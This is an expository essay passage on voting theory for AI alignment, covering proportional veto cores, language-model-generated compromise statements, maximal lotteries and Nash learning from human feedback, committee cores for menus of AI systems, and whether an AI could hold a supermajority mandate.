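Everyone prefers *b* to *c*, so the choice is between *a* and *b*. A simple majority picks *a*, which 40 people rank last. At a quota of 67 neither beats the other, so the ordinary core contains both. Moulin's rule picks *b*, which nobody ranks last. Ianovski and Kondratev think the right answer depends on what the vote is about. A president whom 60 per cent of the public opposed would achieve little, which favours *a*. But if the alternatives are meeting times, choosing *a* leaves the hall half empty, and if they are peace terms in an armed conflict, *a* probably won't end the fighting.

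### What a group can block

A group with a share *s* of the voters blocks an alternative *x* if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to *x*, and that set contains more than 1 − *s* of all the alternatives on the ballot. A group with 30 per cent of the voters must therefore prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives to *x*. The proportional veto core consists of the alternatives that no group blocks. In the example, the 40 voters block *a* because they prefer two-thirds of the alternatives to it and need more than 60 per cent. The 60 voters cannot block *b* because they prefer only a third of the alternatives to it but need more than 40 per cent.

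A united group of voters can rule out the alternatives it ranks lowest, up to a share of the alternatives just under its share of the voters. On the ballot of 1,024 texts of AI values, 30 per cent of voters who agreed completely could rule out the 307 texts they liked least. But if the same 30 per cent disliked a text for opposite reasons and agreed on few better ones, they might be unable to block it.

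A proportional veto prevents some of the strangest outcomes of supermajority rules. With *m* alternatives, the veto core excludes any alternative that more than 1/*m* of the voters rank last. This rules out both the min-max winner that 51 of 100 voters ranked last and the unbeaten text that all but 8 million people ranked last.

An outcome in the veto core can still lose a majority vote, as *b* does by 60 to 40, but only up to a limit. If more than 1 − 1/*m* of the voters prefer *y* to *x*, they block *x*, because *y* alone makes up 1/*m* of the ballot. So no outcome in the veto core can be beaten at a quota above 1 − 1/*m*, the same quota that Nakamura's theorem requires for a guaranteed core. On a long ballot, this limit is close to unanimity. If ten equal groups form the rotating cycle described earlier, all ten alternatives are in the veto core, although each loses to another by 90 per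 cent to 10. An outcome's place in the veto core is thus no evidence that a majority prefers it to its rivals.

### Striking out the worst

The veto core is never empty on a finite ballot. Moulin's proof uses a procedure in which voters take turns striking out the remaining alternative they like least. Mueller had proposed such a procedure in 1978, for ballots made up of one proposal from each voter plus the status quo. The procedure is simplest when there is exactly one more alternative than voters, as in this example from Ianovski and Kondratev.

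| Voter | Ranking, best to worst | Strikes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e, b, c, d, a | a |
| 2 | b, e, c, d, a | d |
| 3 | d, b, e, c, a | c |
| 4 | a, c, d, e, b | b |

Only *e* remains, and no group can block it. With four voters and five alternatives, a group of *k* voters could block *e* only if they all preferred the same 5 − *k* alternatives to it. That would leave *k* alternatives outside the preferred set, including *e*. But each of the *k* voters struck out a different alternative while *e* was still available, so each struck out something they liked less than *e*. Those *k* alternatives and *e* must all be outside the preferred set, which makes *k* + 1 alternatives instead of *k*, so the group cannot block *e*.

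Here *e* is the only option in the veto core. The core is often larger, and the order in which voters cast their vetoes then affects which member survives. Suppose we add a status quo that everyone ranks last to the three-voter cycle over plans A, B and C. Vetoing in the order 1, 2, 3 leaves C, while the order 2, 3, 1 leaves A. All three plans are in the veto core, so it excludes the status quo but does not resolve the cycle.

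For other numbers of voters and alternatives, Moulin copied both until the strikes divided evenly among the voters. So that the order of striking favours nobody, Ianovski and Kondratev let everybody strike at once. In their "veto by consumption", each alternative is like a cake, and all voters eat at the same speed, each from the cake of their worst remaining alternative. The last cake to disappear wins. In the first example, the voters finish *c*, then *a*, and *b* wins. In Ianovski and Kondratev's simulations with random rankings, this method nearly always produced a single winner once there were many voters. The veto core itself is much less decisive, containing half of the alternatives on average when a large electorate ranks a few alternatives at random.

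Moulin also proved that if a rule treats all voters alike and gives groups more than this proportional power, the core is empty for some profiles. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a stronger veto, which a group can use even if its members prefer different alternatives to the one they block. Under this veto, the core is empty for two voters with the rankings *a*, *b*, *c* and *c*, *b*, *a*. The first blocks *c*, the second blocks *a*, and together they block *b*, because each prefers another alternative to it.

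### When most of the ballot is terrible

Moulin's rule measures a group's power as a share of the ballot, so that power depends on which other alternatives are listed. Suppose somebody adds a fourth alternative, *d*, to the first example, and all 100 voters rank it last. To block *a*, the 40 voters must prefer more than 60 per cent of the alternatives to it, and they now prefer only half. So *a* returns to the core, although nobody has changed their mind about *a*, *b* or *c*.

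This would be a serious weakness on a ballot of possible worlds, because a minority could not veto a terrible world if it thought most of the others were even worse. Suppose nine in ten of the worlds contain no people, and in one of the others a majority persecutes 30 per cent of humanity. If the victims would rather be persecuted than extinct, they prefer fewer than 10 per cent of the worlds to that one, far short of the 70 per cent they need to veto it.

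One remedy is to give some alternatives more weight than others. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) allows any weights on voters and alternatives, and Moulin's core is the case where all the weights are equal. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of rules that weight each alternative by the number of voters who rank it among their top *k*. Increasing *k* gives majorities less power and minorities more protection.

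In the example, *d* has no weight when *k* is 1 or 2, so adding it makes no difference. But the winner changes with *k*, so whoever sets *k* would decide between the majority's favourite, *a*, and the compromise, *b*. With *k* = 1, *a* has 60 per cent of the weight and *b* has 40, and only *a* is in the core. With *k* = 2, the weights are 30 per cent for *a*, 50 for *b* and 20 for *c*, and only *b* is in the core.

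### Common ground among endless statements

The problem of weights is hard to avoid when a language model writes the alternatives, because it can write a practically unlimited number. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which is designed to write a statement that a divided group will endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of about five.

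Each member writes a short opinion. A language model drafts many possible group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The members then rank the winners of several such simulated elections and criticise the top-ranked statement, which the machine revises.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, though the mediators were not professionals. Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much each side's opinions influenced the statements. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

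Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that these are only averages. The machine uses the Schulze rule, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise compares chains of majority votes. A slight majority can therefore override a minority completely. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the machine, points out that the machine's designers could give minorities more influence by changing the voting rule. Chooi and colleagues propose requiring the winner to be in the proportional veto core.

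In one example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins under the Schulze rule. That rule is designed so that near-copies of a statement neither help nor hurt its chances, so the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one. Under Moulin's rule, any group with more than 1 per cent of the voters can block the insult if its members prefer all the neutral statements to it.

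Chooi and colleagues handle an unlimited number of statements by replacing the share of alternatives with a probability. They start from a probability distribution over statements, such as the output of a language model for a given prompt. A group with share *s* of the voters blocks a statement if its members all prefer other statements with a combined probability above 1 − *s* + ε. If ε is 0.05, a group with 30 per cent of the voters needs more than 75 per cent of the probability, instead of the 70 per cent it would need without ε.

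The extra ε keeps the core from being empty. Without it, there might always be a better statement, as can happen on any infinite ballot. With it, the voters can take turns striking out their least favourite statements, each removing (1 − ε)/*n* of the total probability. The statements left at the end have a combined probability of ε, and no group can block any of them.

To find such a statement, Chooi and colleagues draw a random sample of statements and repeatedly ask a randomly chosen voter to strike out the worst one left. The sample size depends on ε and the desired confidence, but not on the number of voters, so it is the same for a town as for all of humanity. The sample size grows roughly as 1/ε², and Chooi and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case, because, as in polling, it takes a large sample to detect a nearly even split.

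Identifying a statement in the core is much harder than generating one. With an ε of 0.05, 60 random statements have a 95 per cent chance of including one in the core. To have a 95 per cent chance of picking one, the procedure draws about 48,000 statements. If voters compare only two statements at a time, it needs about 1.1 billion comparisons.

Much smaller samples worked in simulations. For each of six political topics, Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 Americans with different backgrounds. As each person, the model wrote one statement and ranked all 100 statements. They gave the voting rules only 20 voters and 20 statements, then calculated each winning statement's critical ε, which is the smallest ε at which no group among the full 100 voters could block it, so lower values are better.

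Veto by consumption averaged 0.0014 or less on every topic. The Schulze rule averaged between 0.003 and 0.011, which is several times worse on most topics but still close to zero. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, did worse than picking a statement at random. The Schulze rule can pick poor common ground, but in these simulations its typical choice was nearly as good as the veto rule's. Real people might disagree more sharply than 100 people simulated by one model.

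Language models did much worse when they wrote the compromise themselves for an electorate with a strong political leaning. The next table gives the average critical ε for statements about abortion, in percentage points.

| Source of the statement | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model told only the topic | 1.0 | 27.8 |
| Model given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.3 | 10.7 |
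| Random choice | 6.1 | 17.5 |

Without information about the voters, the model's idea of common ground was worse for conservatives than a random statement from their own group.

### Who sets the distribution

The larger the share of the distribution a group prefers to a statement, the fewer voters it needs to block that statement. Suppose a model writes secular statements 90 per cent of the time and traditional ones 10 per cent. Secular voters who prefer every secular statement to a particular traditional one can block it if they make up more than 10 per cent of the electorate, whereas traditional voters who prefer only the traditional statements to a particular secular one would need more than 90 per cent. Such an imbalance is a realistic worry because Zhang and colleagues found that language models seldom offered traditional answers unless asked for diverse ones.

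Chooi and colleagues say that the distribution must be "broadly acceptable to the voters", and discuss several candidates. One is a model before the later stages of training, since such models seem more politically moderate. Another, which they used in the simulations, is to pick a voter at random and write a statement from that person's point of view. A united minority of 30 per cent would then supply 30 per cent of the statements. If the majority preferred all its own statements to the minority's, it could block all of the minority's statements. But the minority could block the roughly 43 per cent of the majority's statements that it liked least, which seems reasonable protection.

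Another option is to weight statements by their total value to voters. Blocking a popular statement would then take a larger group. If a statement was the first choice of more than half the voters and had more than half the total value, it would be the only statement in the core, at least when ε is small enough. But this again requires a common scale for different people's feelings.

These are all defensible but can lead to different outcomes. If the voters choose the distribution, they need another rule for that vote, and if the designers choose it, they decide how much protection each minority gets. Even after the distribution is chosen, many statements may have a critical ε of zero. Chooi and colleagues suggest picking the one with the highest Borda score, which would give the majority some influence over the final choice.

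### Three reasons to refuse consent

Sometimes society only needs to decide which alternatives are acceptable and can leave the choice among them for later. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, with the limits on AI systems as one application. Voters rank the alternatives and say which ones they approve of. Any number of alternatives can be accepted, including none. The paper gives three grounds for rejecting an alternative, and a rule for each.

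The natural way to exclude alternatives with too little support is to set a threshold, such as half of the voters, and accept whatever reaches it. Dong and colleagues proved that a rule must be a threshold of this kind if it treats all voters equally and all alternatives equally, never penalises an alternative for gaining approval, and judges each alternative independently. But a threshold counts 40 people with mild, unrelated objections the same as 40 people who all regard an alternative as a disaster.

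An alternative may also harm a minority disproportionately. The disapproval veto core addresses this by adapting Moulin's core so that only people who disapprove of an alternative can help block it.

The remaining ground is that a clearly better alternative is available. If everyone approves of one alternative, it is hard to justify accepting another that some people reject. The rule here compares alternatives in pairs, counting a voter in favour of *x* over *y* if they approve of *x* but not *y*, or if they disapprove of both and prefer *x*. It keeps an alternative if a chain of these pairwise votes links it to every other, with each alternative in the chain beating or tying the next. If any alternative has unanimous approval, only unanimously approved ones survive.

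Protecting minorities can conflict badly with requiring that voters approve of the chosen alternative. Suppose there are 100 voters and 101 alternatives. Each voter ranks a different alternative last, they all rank the remaining alternative, *d*, second to last, and each disapproves of only their bottom two. Each voter can block the alternative they rank last, so *d* is the only alternative in Moulin's core, even though nobody approves of it and 99 voters approve of each of the others. Letting voters block only alternatives they disapprove of does not help, because they already disapprove of the ones they block.

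Dong and colleagues' approval-weighted veto core combines support with minority protection. It divides the size of a blocking group by the number of people who approve of the alternative the group opposes, instead of by the size of the whole electorate. If 30 of 100 voters oppose *x* and the other 70 approve of it, the group's power is 30/70, or 43 per cent, so the group needs to prefer only 57 per cent of the alternatives to *x* to block it. The following table assumes that everyone outside the group approves of *x*.

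| Group's share of voters | Must prefer more than (Moulin) | Must prefer more than (approval-weighted) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 89% |
| 20% | 80% | 75% |
| 30% | 70% | 57% |
| 40% | 60% | 33% |
| 49% | 51% | 4% |

Small groups have about as much power as under Moulin's rule, but a group of close to half the voters can block nearly anything it dislikes. If more people disapprove of an alternative than approve of it, they can always block it, so everything accepted has the approval of at least half the voters.

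The approval-weighted rule also removes an oddity of the disapproval veto core, where adding a voter who opposes an alternative can stop it from being blocked. If the new voter disagrees with the existing blockers about what would be better, they cannot join the group, but they still enlarge the electorate, so the group's share of it shrinks. Under the approval-weighted rule, adding opponents does not change the number of approvers, so it never helps an alternative.

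However, Moulin's guarantee no longer holds. With the 101 alternatives, the approval-weighted veto core is empty because it excludes *d*, which has no support, and each of the others, to which a single voter objects. Dong and colleagues note that someone content with less protection for minorities could reasonably accept the other 100. If every possible policy for an AI failed this test, the AI would still need some default.

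### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on OpenAI's CoVal data, surveys from nine political elections, a survey about who should receive donated kidneys, the Moral Machine data on dilemmas for self-driving cars, and artificial electorates. In each of the 319 CoVal cases, people ranked four responses and could also mark any of them as unacceptable. The next table shows the number of cases in which each rule accepted at least one response it arguably should not have.

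| Rule | Under half approve | A proportional veto would block it | A unanimous choice was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by half | 0 | 50 | 132–154 |
| Disapproval veto core | 52 | 0 | 132–154 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 | 132–154 |
| Pairwise rule alone | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval-weighted core, then pairwise rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column covers the 175 cases with a unanimously approved response. The range in that column covers the first three rules and another rule that Dong and colleagues tested. Since marking responses was optional, unanimous approval may mean only that nobody bothered to object.

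The disapproval veto core failed more badly on the other data. In all nine political elections and every kidney and Moral Machine case, it accepted an alternative that fewer than half of the voters approved of. In the typical political election, only 4 per cent of voters approved of the least popular candidate it accepted. The approval threshold violated a proportional veto in 37 of the 60 kidney cases, but never in the political or Moral Machine cases. The approval-weighted core met both standards in every case, as the theorems guarantee. It was still fairly permissive, accepting about as many alternatives as the threshold of one half. Adding the pairwise rule narrowed the kidney cases to little more than one alternative.

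Half of the voters may seem too low a threshold for something as permanent as the goals of a very powerful AI. Dong and colleagues leave open whether a natural rule could do the same for two-thirds. Their cruder method multiplies every group's blocking power by the same factor. Tripling it ensures that everything accepted has at least two-thirds approval, but it also lets a united 10 per cent of voters rule out almost 30 per cent of the alternatives. Another simple approach is to accept only alternatives that are in the disapproval veto core and also meet a two-thirds approval threshold. Small minorities would then keep proportional power, but a group that grew past one-third of the voters would go from blocking about a third of the alternatives to blocking anything its members disapproved of.

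## Choosing by lottery or running several AI systems

When majority preferences among three futures form a cycle, whichever future is chosen, a majority would prefer another. One alternative is to draw the outcome at random, with probabilities that depend on the votes. Another is to run several AI systems, so that people who want different things don't have to share one.

### Maximal lotteries

A lottery gives each alternative a probability of being chosen. To compare a lottery with an alternative *y*, we draw an alternative from the lottery and hold a pairwise vote between it and *y*. The lottery is maximal if the alternatives drawn from it get, on average, at least half of the vote against every *y*.

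In the earlier example of 100 voters, A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 40, and C beats A by 20. In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each alternative a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so it picks A with a probability of 40 per cent, B with 20 and C with 40. The status quo, S, loses to all three plans, so its probability is zero. The next table shows the lottery's votes against each rival, counting a draw of the rival itself as a tie.

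| Rival | If A is drawn (40%) | If B is drawn (20%) | If C is drawn (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| S | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The lottery is unbeaten in the sense that no rival gets more than half of the vote on average.

Such a lottery always exists, as Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) explain in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. The argument uses a game in which two players each secretly name an alternative, and the player whose alternative wins the pairwise vote collects the margin from the other. Because the game is the same for both players, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each has a strategy, possibly a random one, that guarantees an average result of at least zero. Such a strategy is a maximal lottery. In rock-paper-scissors, it means playing each move with probability one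 third.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery picks it with certainty. Brandl and colleagues proved that, under some mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only method that meets two further requirements. When two electorates separately choose the same lottery, they must also choose it when they vote together, and adding variants of one alternative must not change the chances of the others. No method without randomness can meet both requirements. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends the result from shares of an electorate to a definite number of voters. The protection against variants is fragile, however, because Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy can change the odds, however close the copy is. This matters when a language model writes the alternatives.

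### Nash learning from human feedback

The same idea can be used to train language models. Standard training gives every response a score, and no set of scores can represent a cycle. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replaced the scores with a preference model, which estimates how likely a random person is to prefer one response to another. They then trained the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, in which people prefer its responses to those of any rival model at least half the time. During training, the preference model compares the language model's responses with those of a blend of its current and original versions, and the estimate is the language model's reward.

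*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proved that the ideal result of this training is a maximal lottery over responses. Actual training also penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour, so it only approximates the lottery.

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three groups of people and three responses. Each group has a firm view about one pair and is indifferent about the other pairs, and their views form a cycle. If the groups make up 32, 34 and 34 per cent of the population, a model trained to maximise scores always gives response 1. If the smallest group grew to slightly more than a third, the model would switch entirely to response 2. A model trained with Nash learning gives the three responses 34, 34 and 32 per cent of the time, and a small change in the groups' sizes changes these figures only slightly.

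Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties or a penalty for straying, the trained model mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other. When there is none, a model that always gives the same response loses to a rival that always gives a response that beats it. If a Condorcet winner exists, any model that sometimes gives something else loses to one that always gives the winner. A mixture must contain at least three responses, because if there were only two, one would beat the other and replace it.

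Liu and colleagues see this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them, with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the vote. The trained model always gives the fourth, although nearly half of people prefer the other response in each comparison. With only two responses, the model would always give the one that 51 per cent of people preferred. Real elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery on a short ballot might seldom involve chance.

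### A single draw

Mixing is fairly harmless in a chatbot. The chatbot answers similar questions millions of times, so many people get a response they like, and someone who dislikes one can ask again. A lottery over irreversible futures would have only one draw. In the example, no alternative beats the lottery before the draw, but whichever plan it picked, at least 60 of the 100 voters would prefer a particular other plan.

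Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would see deciding a high-stakes election by lottery as a failure of democracy. When a vote happens only once, good and bad luck cannot even out, and people who dislike risk may prefer a certain outcome to a lottery that is better on average. Brandl and colleagues think lotteries are better suited to frequent, minor decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch.

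The best argument for a single draw is that it is fair between groups. If half the voters want *a* and the other half want *b*, any rule that picks one without chance favours either some voters or one of the options. Brandl and colleagues follow Condorcet in treating a cycle as the same kind of tie. In a perfectly even cycle, the lottery gives each of the three groups a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite, while choosing A outright would arbitrarily favour one group.

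This argument supports a maximal lottery only when the groups are tied. Such a lottery gives a 49 per cent minority no chance of getting its first choice against a united majority. The minority would have a 49 per cent chance under random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and adopts that person's first choice. But random dictatorship also gives dangerous outcomes a chance. If 1 per cent of people ranked one future first and everyone else ranked it last, that future would have a 1 per cent chance of being chosen. A maximal lottery would never choose it, because it loses to every alternative.

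Brandl and colleagues also suggest treating the lottery's probabilities as shares of something divisible, such as time or money. Humanity could put 40 per cent of its wealth into space, 20 per cent into comfortable lives on Earth and 40 per cent into wilderness. This avoids a single random draw, but the split is a new alternative that nobody has ranked, and a majority might prefer a different split. The average of the three camps' favourite policies had the same weakness.

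### Supermajority support for a lottery

A lottery can easily have baseline approval. Ninety of the 100 voters prefer all three plans to the status quo, so they should also prefer any lottery among those plans to the status quo, however much they dislike risk. If votes are averaged over the draws, a maximal lottery is also unbeaten at every quota above one half.

By the same measure, a lottery that involves any chance can never be a supermajority winner. It gets exactly half of the vote against itself. That half is an average of its results against the alternatives it might draw, so it gets no more than half against at least one of them. The lottery in the example gets exactly half against each of A, B and C.

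People could instead vote on the lotteries themselves, with each voter weighing the risks. The result then depends on how strongly voters prefer some plans to others. Suppose three equal groups form the usual cycle over plans A, B and C, and everyone values their best plan at 1, their middle plan at 0.4 and their worst at 0. A lottery that gives each plan an equal chance is worth about 0.47 to each voter. Two-thirds of voters would rather have this lottery than A for certain, and the same is true of B and C. If the middle plan is worth 0.6 instead, the lottery is worth about 0.53, and two-thirds would rather have A for certain than the lottery. The same is again true of B and C.

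Even in the more favourable case, the lottery can lose to another lottery. A coin toss between A and B is worth 0.7 to one group, 0.5 to another and 0.2 to the third, so two-thirds of voters prefer it to the even lottery. The cycles return because the probabilities must sum to one, and two groups can always gain by shifting some probability at the third's expense. Brandl and colleagues note that averaging the votes over the draws makes the cycles disappear.

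Greenberg's theorem gives the quota that prevents this. The set of lotteries over *m* alternatives has *m* − 1 dimensions, like the set of ways to divide a fixed stock among *m* people. If voters judge lotteries by their average value, guaranteeing an unbeaten lottery therefore requires a quota above 1 − 1/*m*. The *m* alternatives alone require the same quota, so adding lotteries to the ballot does not lower the supermajority needed for a guarantee.

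### Several systems for several groups

If people don't have to share a single AI, they can choose a set of systems, much as voters elect a committee. Conitzer and colleagues suggested that when a group wants to break away, that could be a reason to build it a separate system. The committee core is the usual test of whether any group would want to leave. It differs from the core of a supermajority rule because even small groups have some power.

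Suppose *n* voters fill *k* places, and each voter names the candidates they approve of. A group may claim a share of the places equal to its share of the voters, so each place requires *n*/*k* voters. A committee is in the core if no group can use its places to choose a set of candidates in which every member of the group approves of more candidates than in the existing committee. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) describes this as a form of taxation in which everyone contributes one dollar and no group could do better by leaving with its own money.

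*On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which six voters fill three places from five candidates. The candidates could be AI systems.

| Voters | Systems they approve of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 2, 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 2, 5 |
| 6 | 4, 5 |

If the committee is systems 1, 3 and 5, voters 2 and 3 approve of none of its systems, and voters 4 and 5 each approve of only one. These four voters are two-thirds of the electorate, so they can claim two places. They all do better with systems 2 and 5, so the committee is not in the core. The committee of systems 2, 4 and 5 is in the core.

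Economists have known since Duncan Foley's work in 1970 that a core always exists if candidates can hold fractions of a place, as when systems share a computing budget. The question is harder when places can't be divided. Berker and colleagues called that case a major open problem in December 2025, and it was still open in early September 2026, when Goel and colleagues proved that a core committee exists for up to eight voters. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types*, had already proved that one exists for any number of voters if they cast at most seven different ballots.

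Later that month, the same three researchers proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2026) that a core committee always exists and that a computer can find one efficiently. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof during a long session in which the researchers first asked for an approximate result. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

The proof gives every voter a budget of 1, which they partly spend on committee members they approve of and partly keep in reserve. It requires four things:

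- Each voter's payments and reserve add up to 1.
- No voter pays any member more than they keep in reserve.
- No member receives more than *n*/*k* in total.
- The supporters of any candidate left out have less than *n*/*k* in reserve between them.

Suppose a group prefers another set of candidates. Let each member pay the same as before for candidates in both sets, and their whole reserve for each new candidate they approve of. Each member approves of more candidates in the new set than in the old one, so they gain at least one more approved candidate than they lose. They pay at least as much for each replacement as they did for the candidate it replaces, and their whole reserve for the extra one, so each member pays at least 1 in total. But each new candidate receives less than *n*/*k* and each of the others at most *n*/*k*, so the group is too small to claim enough places for the whole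 set.

To find such payments, Becker and colleagues choose the committee and payments with the highest score on a measure that rewards even spending. The supporters of any candidate left out must then have less than *n*/*k* in reserve, because otherwise swapping that candidate in for a suitable member would raise the score further.

The theorem assumes that people value a committee by the number of its members they approve of. That suits a parliament better than a menu of AI assistants, from which someone might use only their favourite. If people care only about their favourite, the core can be empty. Suppose six voters are choosing three systems. Three voters rank A, B and C above all other systems, in the usual cycle, and the other three do the same with D, E and F. Whichever systems are chosen, at least one group of voters gets no more than one of its own three. Two voters in that group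 then prefer the same unchosen system to everything on the menu, and two voters are enough to claim a place, so no menu is in the core.

### A menu of two value profiles

Mitic and colleagues also tested 23 existing language models on the ten trade-offs from their survey, wording each trade-off in 21 ways. No model ranked autonomy or helpfulness first, although 37 per cent of the survey's participants did.

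They then calculated how well the 23 models would serve these people if each person used the one that suited them best. A person's benefit from a model is found by multiplying the weight the person gives each of the five values by the weight the model gives it, then adding the results. Regret is how far this benefit falls short of what the best possible model for that person would provide.

| Menu | Average regret | Regret of the worst-served group |
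|---|---|---|
| 23 existing models | 0.140 | 0.201 (autonomy first) |
| Honesty, autonomy | 0.074 | 0.247 (equity first) |
| Safety, honesty, autonomy | 0.032 | 0.215 (equity first) |

A menu of only two hypothetical profiles, one devoted to honesty and the other to autonomy, reduced average regret by 47 per cent. But it was worse than the existing models for people who put equity first. A menu of autonomy and equity would protect the worst-served group better, with an average regret of about 0.102. The designer of a small menu must therefore choose between minimising average regret and protecting the worst-served group.

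The measure of benefit strongly favours extreme profiles. Suppose someone gives the five values weights of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. A model with exactly those weights scores 0.225, while a model that puts all its weight on the person's top value scores 0.30. By this measure, a single model devoted to honesty does about as well as all 23 existing ones. But few people would want an assistant that was completely honest and gave no weight to safety.

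Mitic and colleagues say that comparison is meant to show how similar current models are, and they do not recommend deploying such a model. They also require every system on a menu to meet a minimum standard for all users. When they measured benefit by how closely a model matched a person's own weights, the best small menu had three mixed profiles instead. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that existing models span a narrow range than that these two profiles have an advantage. The sample was entirely American, and the main calculation assumes that people find the model that suits them best.

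### Choices that everyone must share

A menu works well for assistants because one person's choice usually leaves others free to choose differently. If one user wants a resignation letter immediately and another wants advice first, two assistants can satisfy both without a vote. However, Halpern and colleagues warn that an assistant fitted closely to one person may narrow the information that person sees and reinforce what they already believe.

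Other requests affect people who never chose the assistant. If a user can get help with a possible military drone from an assistant that puts autonomy first, the drone may endanger people whose own assistants would have refused. All the available systems would then need some common limits, which people would have to agree on collectively.

The committee core does not set such limits, because it counts only the systems people approve of. A third of the voters can claim one of three places for a system that everyone else expects to be disastrous, and the others have no grounds to object as long as they get systems they like in the remaining places. Three very powerful AIs with incompatible goals would still have to act in the same world, and people could not opt out of the results by using a different AI.

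## Whether an AI could hold a supermajority mandate

The voting results suggest a sceptical argument against letting any AI reshape the world on humanity's behalf. It has three premises:

1. An AI with sweeping power needs a mandate to use it.
2. It has a mandate only if a supermajority prefers the outcome it pursues to every feasible alternative.
3. People want such different worlds that no outcome has this support.

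If all three are true, no such AI can be legitimate, however well it behaves.

### Why sweeping power might need a mandate

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that whoever controls a superintelligence could become something like a world government. The builders must decide whom the system obeys or what constitution it follows, and their governing board would probably make the final decision wherever the constitution was unclear. If AI soon did more than 99 per cent of the economy's work, that board could determine what happened to everyone, and it would also decide whether to give that power away.

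An AI that only carried out lawful instructions from existing governments might not need a mandate of its own. But few governments have authority over people outside their borders, and none has it over the whole future.

A more serious difficulty is that doing nothing has no supermajority mandate either. In the earlier example of 100 voters, the status quo lost to each of three plans by 90 votes to 10. If lacking a mandate rules out every plan, it ought to rule out the status quo too, unless inaction needs less justification than action. Inaction often does need less, because waiting usually leaves people free to choose later. That reason doesn't apply if waiting lets somebody less careful build the AI first.

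### Approval over a single fallback

Taken literally, the requirement to beat every feasible alternative is impossible to meet, even if people agree about everything important. Nearly everyone is indifferent between two worlds that differ only in a trivial detail, so neither would get two-thirds of the vote against the other. The requirement makes sense only for a list of alternatives that differ in ways people care about, and somebody has to choose that list.

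Constitutions don't meet this standard. The US Constitution of 1787 took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. The states voted for or against one text, with the Articles of Confederation as the fallback, and nobody asked whether a supermajority preferred that text to every other one the framers could have written. The framers also chose the nine-state quota, replacing the Articles' requirement that all thirteen states agree to an amendment.

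If baseline approval is enough for a constitution, it might be enough for an AI. But several incompatible plans can have baseline approval at once, as the three plans did in the 100-voter example, and then whoever chooses which plan goes to a vote decides the outcome.

The value of this power depends on the fallback. Suppose again that 100 voters want to spend 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 per cent of humanity's wealth on space, and that each voter prefers whichever of two figures is closer to their own. A change needs 67 votes. An official who wants as much spending as possible can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

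| Fallback | Highest figure that would pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 30% | 37% |
| 34% to 67% | No change would pass |

When the fallback is no spending, everyone whose favourite is 34 per cent or more would prefer 67 per cent to nothing. An official who disliked space could offer 1 per cent instead, and all 100 voters would accept. Both officials could truthfully claim a supermajority. A higher quota narrows the range of proposals they could pass. If a change needed 90 votes, the most the first official could get would be 21 per cent. But a higher quota also makes a bad fallback harder to replace.

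The builders of an AI might influence the fallback as well as the offer. If they could convince voters that a reckless rival would otherwise go ahead, voters would compare the builders' plan with the rival's instead of with the present. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists other ways to get the desired answer, such as counting only allies, asking loaded questions or gerrymandering. In his most extreme case, someone kills everybody who disagrees, and an AI designed to follow the values of all living people then finds a consensus.

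Baseline approval is therefore weak evidence of a mandate when one group controls both the proposal and the fallback. The evidence is much stronger if opponents can propose alternatives and the fallback is acceptable to voters.

### How Collective Constitutional AI set its quota

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had 1,002 American adults help write principles for a language model (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants proposed statements about how an AI should behave and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Of the 1,127 statements proposed, 275 remained after moderation, and each person voted on an average of 34.

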